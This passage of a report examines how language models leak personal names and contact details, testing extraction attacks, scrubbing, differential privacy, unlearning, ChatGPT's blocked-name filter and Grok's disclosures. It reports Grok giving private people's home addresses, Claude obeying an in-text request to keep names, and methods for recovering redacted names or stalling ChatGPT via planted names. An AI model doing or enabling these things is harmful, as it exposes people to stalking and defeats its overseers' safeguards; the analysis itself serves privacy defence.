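The two results are compatible because the models were trained differently. Fine-tuning goes over a small set of texts repeatedly, while pretraining covers a vast amount of text and may leave little trace of any single page. A membership test would therefore be unlikely to tell Tolliver reliably whether a large model had trained on a page about her, and a negative result would not show that the page was absent from the training data.

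### Recovering the name itself

Most of these experiments test whether contact details can be extracted. None of the 483 details in Subramani and colleagues' sample is a name. Luo and colleagues and Nakka and colleagues often put the name in the prompt and ask for an email address or phone number. The Twitter handles in Nazare and colleagues' work are closer to names, since a handle can identify a person, but a handle is often a version of a name already in the passage. The question about the town clerk gives a description and asks for a name, and the reversal curse makes it risky to assume similar rates.

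To test whether names could be extracted, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on three sets of text: European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They then removed people's names from sentences in that text and tried to restore them using the model. Similarly, if a council published minutes with a complainant's name blacked out, but a model had trained on the full version, someone with the redacted minutes could try to recover the name from the model.

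In the simplest method, the researchers gave the model the words before the gap and took its continuation. In a more effective method, they had the model propose names in 64 attempts, put each name into the gap, and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable. This method also uses the words after the name, even though the model predicts text only from left to right. In a third test, the researchers supplied a list of candidate names that included the right one. The table gives the results for the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

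| Text used for fine-tuning | Words before the name | Words on both sides | Choice from 100 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 5.8% | 18.3% | 70% |
| Enron emails | 1.8% | 12.7% | 51% |
| Healthcare reviews | 0.7% | 1.7% | 28% |

Random choice from 100 names would be right 1 per cent of the time. With 500 names, the model still picked the right one in 51 per cent of the court cases. Without a list, the method failed mainly because the model often did not propose the right name. When the model did propose the right name for the Enron emails, the method chose it about 70 per cent of the time. Someone with a shortlist, such as a staff directory, could therefore identify a person much more easily than someone without one.

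To account for guessing, Lukas and colleagues also ran the same tests on GPT-2 before fine-tuning and excluded every name it could already predict, such as one that also appeared in a web address in the same sentence. This check serves the same purpose as cue control, but it excludes only names the original model guessed, not every name that resembles something in the prompt. It can still miss real disclosures. If a private person shares a film star's name, for example, the original model might predict the name because of the film star, and the check would exclude it.

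These rates apply to small, old models that had recently been trained on the text, and two protective measures in the same paper reduced them sharply. The researchers also had the exact sentence with only the names missing. Someone who asks a chatbot who was town clerk of Tarnmouth in 1994 uses their own words. Nazare and colleagues measured a drop in recovery after paraphrasing, which suggests that such a question would be much less likely to recover the name.

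## Experiments with measures that remove or protect names

A developer can remove names from the text before training, limit what the model learns from any one text during training, or alter the finished model. Most of these measures reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, and a few create new risks for people they were not meant to affect.

### Scrubbing the training text

The simplest scrubbing tools use pattern matching. One rule might find phone numbers by looking for three digits, a space and four more digits, and another might find email addresses by looking for the @ sign. This doesn't work for names, because they have no format that separates them from other words. Developers instead use a trained model to label words that seem, from context, to refer to a person.

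*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a review of the European Commission's measures for anonymising Google search data, explains why these detectors have difficulty recognising names. Many surnames are also common words, often for trades, and text such as a search query may lack the capital letters and grammar that would mark them as names. Detectors find phone numbers easily when the digits are written together, but people often split them into groups of varying length.

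OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that detects personal details and sorts them into eight categories, including private names, addresses and phone numbers. On a standard test it found 98 per cent of the details, and 94 per cent of its detections were correct. OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and that its performance may vary with language and naming conventions.

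The tool did worse on most other text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 benchmarks and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of details found (recall, R) with the share of detections that are correct (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The average was 0.40 for people's names, 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers. A plain average over the five datasets in the paper's breakdown gives a smaller gap, with 0.57 for names, 0.71 for email addresses and 0.67 for phone numbers. On invented medical text, the tool found 82 per cent of the details, but only 32 per cent of its detections were exactly right, so a developer using it would also delete a lot of harmless text.

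OpenAI's tool did worst on names in non-Latin scripts. In general text, its score for names was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI designed it to leave public information in place, so it may have been right to keep some of the names it missed in encyclopaedic text. But that would not explain why the Persian and Ukrainian scores were a tenth of the English score or less.

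### Unusual names

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 language models and two dedicated tools, Flair and PrivateAI, detect people's names. They used more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into five short passages that would make sense for either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. For comparison, they used 200 of the most popular American first names.

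| Detector | Popular names found | Ambiguous names found (average) | Place-like names | Mineral-like names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 82% | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 78% | 97% | 47% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 76% | 93% | 41% |
| PrivateAI | 99.5% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 62% | 87% | 12% |

Mistaking a surname for an organisation matters less if the tool also removes organisations, because the name is still deleted. But the models often left mineral-like names out of their results, and those names would stay in the text. The passages were deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a set of names that models often got wrong. When the researchers warned GPT-5-mini about unusual names and gave it an example much like the test, it found 93 per cent, but a developer would not normally know in advance which example to give.

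A high overall detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose a collection of web pages mentions names a million times, and a detector catches 97 per cent of the mentions and misses 30,000. If 950,000 of the mentions are of common names and the detector catches 99 per cent of those, it misses 9,500. The other 20,500 misses are among the 50,000 mentions of unusual names, so the detector catches only 59 per cent of those. DeepSeek V3 also averaged 59 per cent on the ambiguous names. Unusual names would make up 5 per cent of the mentions before scrubbing and 68 per cent of those left afterwards.

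The chance that a detector misses a person's name at least once can also be higher than its chance of missing a single mention. If Tolliver's name is on 20 pages and the detector has an independent 3 per cent chance of missing it on each page, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one page keeps her name. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that mislabels a name as a mineral on one page may well do so on others.

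Requests within a text can also interfere with removing names from it. Pham and colleagues tested the summarising step of Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying how people use Claude. Claude was instructed to leave names out of the summaries, but ambiguous names appeared in 3.9 per cent of them. The figure was 18.2 per cent when the user's message also asked the chatbot to keep the name intact, apparently because Claude took the request as an instruction to itself. Popular names appeared in 7.6 per cent of summaries with or without the request, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

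### What scrubbing achieves and costs

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on European court cases after masking every name and other personal detail that their detectors found. They could then extract essentially no names, and they picked the right name from 100 candidates 1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But they also used automatic detectors to decide what counted as a name in the tests, so a name that the detectors missed could have stayed in the training data without showing up in the results.

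Scrubbing raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 9 to 16. Part of the increase came from names the model could no longer predict.

Removing a name may not hide the person, because a description such as "the town clerk of Tarnmouth in 1994" could still identify them, and no pattern or name detector would flag it. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together are enough to identify between 63 and 87 per cent of Americans.

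### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. The argument for it is the link between repetition and memorisation found in the extraction tests on GPT-2. It also takes fairly little extra work, since it does not change how the model trains.

Deduplication removes repeated passages, but the same fact can appear in many different passages. If 40 differently worded notices give Tolliver's phone number, deduplication may leave all 40 in place. Varied wording also helped models link details to names in the experiments with invented biographies, so the notices that remain could be more useful than exact duplicates to someone who knows only her name.

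A model can also disclose personal information that appears only once in its training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on this text for three passes, then gave it 25,000 prompts taken from unrelated web text. The model produced 283 of the addresses.

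How often a name occurs is an imperfect guide to whether a model will produce it, despite the proportional link that Lukas and colleagues found. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that frequency explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often a model produced each name from a set of German hospital records. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step much larger. They suspect that context matters more, including how useful the surrounding text is for the task.

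### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record on the model, whether or not the record contains anything a detector would recognise. At every training step, the software works out how each example would change the weights, cuts large changes down to a fixed maximum and adds random noise to the total. The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For a training process M and any set of possible outcomes O,

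Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Including a record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its value without the record, plus a very small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

Suppose the record is the one page with Tolliver's phone number, and a model trained without that page would have a one in ten million chance of producing it. With ε at 2, including the page can raise the chance to no more than about 7 in ten million, and with ε at 8, to no more than about 3 in 10,000. The protection is weaker if someone has a shortlist. A model choosing among 100 names has a 1 per cent chance of being right without the page. An ε of 2 allows that to rise to about 7 per cent, and an ε of 8 sets no useful limit.

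Lukas and colleagues tested the method with ε at 8. The table shows their results for the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

| Fine-tuning text | Training names extracted: unprotected | With differential privacy | Right choice from 100 names: unprotected | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 70% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 51% | 4% |
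| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 28% | 4% |

The commonly quoted leakage of about 3 per cent comes from the court cases. For the healthcare reviews, differential privacy only halved the share of names extracted. The protected models never produced a name that occurred only once in the training text, though the unprotected models sometimes did. Differential privacy raised perplexity on the court cases from 9 to 14.

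Leakage persists because differential privacy protects individual records, and a person may appear in many of them. If ten colleagues each mention Tolliver's illness in an email, the method hides whether any one of those emails was in the data, but the model can still learn about the illness from the other nine. Lukas and colleagues write that differential privacy hides "by whom" the data was contributed but does not account for "about whom" it is.

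### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

Google tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its output with the next 50 tokens. Google detected no memorisation, even counting near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some text.

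Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test on a more demanding sample of 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice the size and trained on the same mixture of data, completed 10.9 per cent, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7 per cent. Differential privacy therefore seems to have reduced the memorisation of repeated passages by about 30 per cent.

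The two results are compatible because most passages in a random sample are rare, and the guarantee protects rare passages. Google counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record, so the guarantee weakens with every copy. Its sampling could include a document from a favoured source up to seven times. For seven identical sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to guarantee much protection. Deduplication and differential privacy are therefore complementary, and a developer who deliberately repeats good sources loses some of the benefit of both.

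Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 attempts, it produced information that matched a real person. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether the model had memorised those details or assembled them from familiar parts.

### Less memorisation, more false statements

This protection has considerable drawbacks. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna (2025) report in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that noise also makes training less stable.

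Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a model that has learned less about people tends to make false statements about them rather than decline more questions. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles from their titles, and used another model to check each claim. For articles on recent AI products, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 per cent after differentially private fine-tuning with ε at 8. The original GPT-J, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9 per cent, so the protected model had apparently learned nothing useful from them. In the same test, VaultGemma scored 43 per cent and Gemma 3 1B scored 52 per cent.

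The noise appears to spread the model's probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A protected model could therefore be less likely to reveal Tolliver's real birthday and more likely to invent one. However, the study's articles were about science and technology, and the researchers did not test models trained to abstain.

They also measured how often a fact must occur before a protected model learns it. Without noise, GPT-2 learned invented facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. With ε at 13 or less, it learned none, even at that frequency. These thresholds apply to a small experiment. VaultGemma learned some facts with ε at 2, probably because each of its training steps averaged over about half a million sequences, which dilutes the noise.

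### Fine-tuning on private records

A hospital may fine-tune a model on its own records without ever wanting it to output a patient's name. Szep and colleagues tested whether such a model still memorises names that appear only in the text it reads, never in the answers it learns to give. Their largest private dataset contained 26,306 German discharge summaries, from which the model learned to write follow-up plans. To test memorisation, they gave the model the 50 tokens before a patient's or other person's name, plus the first character of the name.

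They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three main defences:

- **Differential privacy** during fine-tuning.
- **UnDial**, an unlearning method that trains the finished model to give lower scores to the tokens of selected names. The researchers applied it to a fifth of the names and tested it on others.
- **Preference training**, which shows the model pairs of passages and rewards it for preferring the one with the personal details masked.

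The table gives results for a Llama model with one billion parameters, averaged over several training runs except in the first row.

| Training | Names completed correctly | Different names among them | Score on the medical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25 | 15 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.70 |
| UnDial | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.70 |
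| Preference training | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.72 |

Differential privacy cut the number of correct completions by 40 per cent, the most of any method, and made the model slightly worse at its task. But the number of different names completed correctly hardly changed in any row. The original model completed 15 names without having trained on the records, presumably because a common German name is easy to guess from its first letter and context. Fine-tuning mainly made the model repeat such names more often, and the defences brought the count back to about its original level. The test therefore gives little evidence that the model could reveal the names of many patients that it could not already guess, although fine-tuning made it more confident about names in the records generally.

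The best defence also depended on the model. In a single run on a model with eight billion parameters, preference training left 3 correct completions, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning and 50 with differential privacy. Preference training also lowered the task score from 0.74 to 0.70. A fourth method, which penalised the model for predicting names while it was learning the task, increased correct completions to 6,841 on the one-billion-parameter model. Adding preference training to differential privacy did not combine the strengths of the two.

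### Ripple effects

Protecting one person can change the risk to others. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of their Enron addresses, from a tenth to all of them, and counted how many addresses from the first tenth each model produced. The model trained on only that tenth produced 5 of them, while the model trained on the full set produced 39 of the same addresses. The paper reports that the largest increase was about 7.5 times.

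That increase appeared when the software picked each token partly at random, as chatbots usually do. When it always picked the most likely token, the count rose only from 3 to 4. The increase may have occurred because a model trained on more Enron addresses generates more text in that format, and some of the resulting addresses match those of real people. The researchers counted any match as an extraction, so some of the 39 may have been chance combinations of common first names and surnames.

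They did find that some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text, and that these addresses usually shared parts of a name with that text. When the researchers removed the overlapping text for 177 such cases and repeated the training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. In the same way, training on documents about another Tolliver could make Maren Tolliver's address easier to extract, even if none of them mentions her.

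Removing some people's addresses also exposed other people's. The researchers deleted from the training data every address the model had produced, retrained it and gave it the same prompts. It then produced addresses it had not produced before. They repeated this for four rounds, until no new addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer addresses, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the effect.

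The original model already gave the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, so they had been close to extraction from the start. If a developer removes Colin Thorsby's details, the model may begin to disclose someone else's, and a developer who retests only Thorsby's would not notice. The removal tests included less than a tenth of a per cent of the total addresses, and the experiment did not cover names, phone numbers or postal addresses.

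### Unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch for every removal request would be extremely expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead, ideally without affecting its answers to unrelated questions. Developers often cannot use the original training documents, so one benchmark, *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), uses public facts about each subject as the list of things to forget. A developer using this approach to unlearn Tolliver's details would first have to compile them.

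One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the selected facts, so each step makes the correct answer less likely. Another, negative preference optimisation, treats the correct answer as a bad example. A third, the task vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models. Their questions drew on facts from Wikidata, including many about people, and on the Harry Potter books. They asked for each fact directly and through several kinds of indirect question. For example, a model made to forget that a man named Louis Joseph was a French citizen might still be able to say on which continent he held citizenship. They scored each method by the share of accuracy it removed:

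forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

The table shows this score for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage. A chain question links two facts, as in the example. An elimination question rules out the alternatives, and a backward question starts from a consequence that turned out to be false.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
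| Negative preference optimisation | 72 | 61 | 31 | 27 |
| Task vector | 59 | 64 | 35 | 28 |

If the model could answer 80 of 100 questions of each type before negative preference optimisation, it would still answer about 22 direct questions and about 59 backward ones afterwards. A developer who tested only direct questions would greatly overestimate how much the model had forgotten. Some methods did worse, and one made Llama more accurate on backward questions than before. A high score for forgetting can also be misleading, because a method that damages reasoning in general would also lower accuracy on the harder questions.

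*Recovery after compression.* Removed facts can also return without any new information. Qian and colleagues found that repeated sampling, compression and changes in prompting could bring back removed knowledge. Compression is the easiest of these to overlook, since developers commonly compress models before release to save memory. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes a typical weight in an eight-billion-parameter model by around 0.000001, while the rounded values are about 0.0008 apart. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before, and the compressed model behaves much as it would have without unlearning.

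The paper cites earlier work in which compression to four bits per weight restored up to 83 per cent of the removed knowledge. In its own tests of gradient-based methods, the recoveries were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.07 on its scoring scale. The paper proposes making each change large enough to survive the rounding. Whichever method a developer uses, testing the uncompressed model does not establish what the released, compressed version can still recall.

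### Effects on recall of public figures

A chatbot should be able to name a head of state, but measures that hide every name, such as scrubbing all detected names, would prevent that. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem with a detector that, according to the company's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. It is hard to tell from a name alone whether a person is well known. *Anonymous in Name Only* points out that a full name can be common even if nobody who has it is well known, so a detector could keep a private person's name because many others share it.

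Deduplication probably does the least harm, because the web describes famous people in many different ways and most of those descriptions would survive.

Of these measures, differential privacy in pretraining has the most clearly measured drawback. VaultGemma, which was pretrained this way, has a low TriviaQA score that shows a large loss of well-known facts, although the method should in principle preserve facts that occur in many records. Applying differential privacy only in fine-tuning avoids most of this loss. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-J's accuracy on articles from its original training data after such fine-tuning. However, private details from pretraining remain just as available.

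Less is known about the other two measures. Szep and colleagues trained models to withhold all personal details, with no exception for public figures, and checked only whether the models could still do their financial or medical tasks. Unlearning can target one person, but Qian and colleagues found that it is hard with existing methods to make a model forget information thoroughly, prevent its recovery and preserve the model's abilities all at once.

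Tolliver falls between the two groups because she held a public post but few people have written about her. A detector might classify her as a private person and mask her name, and differential privacy would suppress a fact found on a single page even if the public has a good reason to know it.

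## What deployed chatbots do with names

A developer can inspect its chatbot's training data, filters and search results, but users and journalists usually see only the replies. They can prove that a chatbot gave out an address or stopped mid-reply at a name, but often can't tell why. In late 2024, ChatGPT failed to write a handful of names, and this drew so much attention that OpenAI explained part of the cause.

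### The blocked names

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When the name came up, the chatbot displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. A few days later, 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* described the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Users and reporters soon found other affected names, including those of Australian mayor Brian Hood, CNBC presenter David Faber, and Italian data protection regulator Guido Scorza.

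By Tuesday 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still caused the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

ChatGPT was blocking certain names long before the practice drew publicity. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the practice back to at least mid-2023, when the site's reporter found that Hood's name stopped the chatbot. Zittrain's students had noticed the block on his name at least a year before the story spread.

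These observations all date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI said in December 2024 that it intended to build something more refined. The observations therefore do not show whether ChatGPT still blocks any of the five names in 2026.

### OpenAI's explanation and other people's guesses

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation to Zittrain, who knew some of its staff from academic workshops. He described it in an essay for The Atlantic, which the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025) reprints. The company said ChatGPT treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making false statements about the person. The block was a patch from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, and OpenAI had left it largely unchanged.

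The company would discuss only Zittrain's own case with him. Around 2023, it had spot-checked the names of a few professors, and the checker apparently saw something false enough to add Zittrain to its list of blocked names. He had never complained or asked to be blocked. The reasons for blocking most of the other names are still only inferred.

| Name | Known facts | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name by mistake | That the mistake concerned a particular David Mayer |
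| Jonathan Zittrain | OpenAI added him after a spot check | None needed |
| Brian Hood | He threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been imprisoned for bribery; in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements | That OpenAI kept this agreement by blocking his name, and that his was the first name on the list |
| Jonathan Turley | In April 2023 he publicised a false accusation of sexual harassment; he did not sue | That the false accusation led to the block |
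| Guido Scorza | He publicised his use of the GDPR to make requests of OpenAI | That the block was OpenAI's response |
| David Faber | ChatGPT blocked his name | That he had made a privacy request, or that ChatGPT had made false statements about him |

The timing is good evidence for the guess about Hood. A reader of the technology blog Techdirt pointed out the block on Hood's name about a month after Hood threatened to sue, according to the blog's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. The false claim was especially damaging because Hood was the whistleblower in the bribery case.

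In Turley's case, ChatGPT invented a student trip to Alaska and a Washington Post article as the source for the accusation. He says OpenAI never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), Turley suggests that the people on the list are linked by false stories about them. That fits Hood, Zittrain and Turley himself, but there is no public evidence of a false story about Faber or Scorza.

Reporters' tests showed that neither suing OpenAI nor being cited in a suit against it was enough to get a name blocked. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but Ars Technica found that his name caused no error. Turley's name was blocked even though he had not sued. Turley and Zittrain had both written work cited in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, but ChatGPT worked normally when 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there.

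Reporters also disagreed about how much they knew. Ars Technica claimed in a headline to know the reason for the blocks, and Techdirt objected that its article offered the same speculation as everyone else's. In a reply under the post, the Ars reporter, Benj Edwards, argued that OpenAI had read the article and not disputed it. A company's silence is weak evidence, particularly when it has declined to comment. Zittrain's essay later confirmed Edwards's view that OpenAI used the filter to prevent false statements, but it gave privacy requests as a second reason, which Techdirt had suspected in Scorza's case.

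The mistake over Mayer led to the most speculation. Some Reddit users decided the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, and conspiracy theories followed without any evidence. Another candidate was David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and his family said the confusion had disrupted his travel, payments and academic correspondence. The Deccan Herald reported that OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block.

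When The Independent asked ChatGPT why, the chatbot gave only a vague list of possible causes: privacy concerns, biased data, incomplete data and a problem with its filters.

### Why the block was probably outside the model

A model that has learned to decline a request normally writes a complete reply, such as an explanation that it does not share private details. ChatGPT's replies instead stopped partway through a sentence or even a word. In Zittrain's tests, the reply sometimes ended before his name and sometimes after the first few syllables. Separate software that checks the text as the model produces it would explain both the abrupt stops and their varied timing.

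Users also got the error when they typed Mayer's name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. Only the reply would have contained the name in its normal form, so the software must have been checking at least the output.

Willison (2024) noted in *3rd December 2024* that the block affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, not developers who used the company's models through its programming interface. If training had taught a model to avoid the names, the effect should have appeared in both places. OpenAI's references to a "patch" and to a tool that had "flagged" a name also suggest that the block did not come from training.

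Zittrain reports a theory that users could see the filter at work because checking each reply in full before displaying it would slow down every conversation, although most are harmless. Letting the text appear and stopping it when necessary is faster, but it leaves half-finished sentences on the screen.

### What a fixed list does to other people and documents

A filter that checks text against a list of names cannot distinguish between people who share a name. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people may be called David Mayer. If 500 people share a name and users mention each equally often, 499 of every 500 replies the filter blocks are about someone other than the person on the list. The other 499 people would also have trouble using the chatbot for anything that includes their own name, such as a job application.

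A fixed list does much less harm to namesakes when the name is unusual, whereas scrubbing works best on common names. A fixed list therefore best suits people with rare names who want ChatGPT not to mention them at all.

Blocking a name also blocks true statements about the person. Hood objected to the claim that he had been imprisoned, but with his name blocked, ChatGPT could not credit him with exposing the bribery either. When Zittrain asked who had founded Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, the chatbot named two of his colleagues but not him. A reader who did not know the answer could have taken that list as complete.

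Any document that contains a blocked name can cause the same problem. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Ars Technica expected that ChatGPT would be unable to answer questions about the site's own article on the blocks, because the text it retrieved from the web would include the names. Someone could also keep ChatGPT from processing a web page by adding a blocked name to it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image could have a similar effect. He put "David Mayer" in barely legible lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped for no reason that would be obvious to the user.

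The list also offers only narrow protection, because it applies to one company's app and other products can make the same false statements. The Washington Post found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation against Turley. The errors that the list caused were also conspicuous, and they drew attention to the people on it, including any who had asked for privacy.

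The filter can reasonably be defended as an emergency measure. Zittrain argues that only a coarse filter is sure to remove a particular word, because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's reply considerably. A missing name may also harm someone less than a chatbot that keeps accusing them of a crime. Techdirt says the filter may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but is neither sustainable nor sensible. Techdirt instead blames people who publish a chatbot's output without checking it, a view that would give Turley no remedy against the developer.

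Turley and Zittrain object to how little the company disclosed. Turley asks whether people should have a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, and acknowledges that American law has no precedent for one. Zittrain proposes an independent public record of deliberate changes to what chatbots can say. He compares it to Lumen, a database at his centre that records changes Google makes to its search results after legal demands, mainly over copyright. Lumen does not yet cover privacy requests, because publishing them could expose the information that someone wanted removed. A record of blocked names would have the same problem.

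### Training a model to decline

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to respond according to what the user wants to know about a person. The chatbot can name Maren Tolliver but withhold her home address, even if she has never contacted the developer. This protection is less certain than a filter that blocks every exact match of a name, because the model has to judge each request.

OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for private details even if they are already public. Many people's addresses, for example, can be found online.

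xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach with its chatbot, Grok. In December 2025, the model card, a document describing the system and its safeguards, said that filters should reject classes of harmful requests, but requests for personal information were not specifically among those listed. The company's terms of service did prohibit "violating a person's privacy". Terms of service bind the user, however, and a model does not decline a request merely because the user has agreed not to make it.

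### Home addresses from Grok

Reporters at the technology site Futurism tested Grok that month. They gave its free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, in prompts as short as a name followed by the word "address". Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes the results:

| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
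| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A work address | 4 |
| Addresses or other details of different people | 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The numbers add up to 34, so one name probably falls into two categories. Grok produced a correct current or former home address for about half the people. It often added details the reporters had not requested, including phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy.

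The 12 results about other people involve a different kind of harm. Grok often returned a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then prompted the user for more information to narrow the search. Someone looking for a former partner could go to a stranger's home, so a private person with a common name can be at risk from a search for someone else.

The test shows that Grok could disclose private addresses with very little prompting, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. If the 33 names were a random sample, the result would be consistent with Grok disclosing current home addresses for anywhere from about 17 to 47 per cent of names. The reporters did not say how they chose the names, and a sample of younger people or of people outside the United States might have given a very different figure. The refusals by other chatbots are also limited evidence, because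 a chatbot that disclosed an address for 5 per cent of names would have about an 18 per cent chance of refusing all 33.

Later accounts brought more attention but no new measurements. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an incident monitor entry based on press articles, classifies the disclosures as harm that has already occurred. In *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, Sherman (2026) cites the Futurism test and asks chatbot companies not to help people "doxx" others (expose their private details) with information from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information.

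### Search or memory

Harrison Dupré believes that Grok found the addresses in databases that collect personal records from across the web, then compared them with social media profiles, workplace sites and school records. xAI did not respond to her request for comment, so this is unconfirmed, but the extraction tests make it likely. Given little more than a name, the multilingual model mGPT reproduced fewer than 0.01 per cent of the phone numbers in its training data, while Grok gave current home addresses for 30 per cent of the people in the test. The models and the personal details differ, but memory alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Grok's lists of current and former addresses also look like the records that people-search sites sell.

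If the explanation is right, most of the measures that developers apply during training would have made little difference. OpenAI excludes sites known to collect personal data from its training text, but that alone does not stop a search tool from retrieving their pages. To prevent disclosure through search, a developer would have to exclude those sites from the search results too, train the model to withhold what it finds, or filter the reply.

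Grok saved the user much of the work of searching people-search sites, which are crowded and hard to use, and matching the results. That could matter a great deal to someone with a passing impulse to find a person. Grok arguably revealed nothing new, since the databases already exist, and Harrison Dupré notes that they generally do not violate American federal privacy law. The journalist Matt Novak points out in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) that American cities once distributed phone books with nearly everyone's number and address. But a phone book did not connect a person's home with their workplace, former addresses and children, while people-search sites offer some of those connections.

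### A second test, with different results

Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number in May 2026. The two tests almost reversed the positions of ChatGPT and Grok.

| Chatbot | Harrison Dupré, December 2025: private people's addresses | Novak, May 2026: his phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Gave current home addresses for 10 of 33 people | Refused |
| ChatGPT | Declined | Gave a former number and, on request, a former address |
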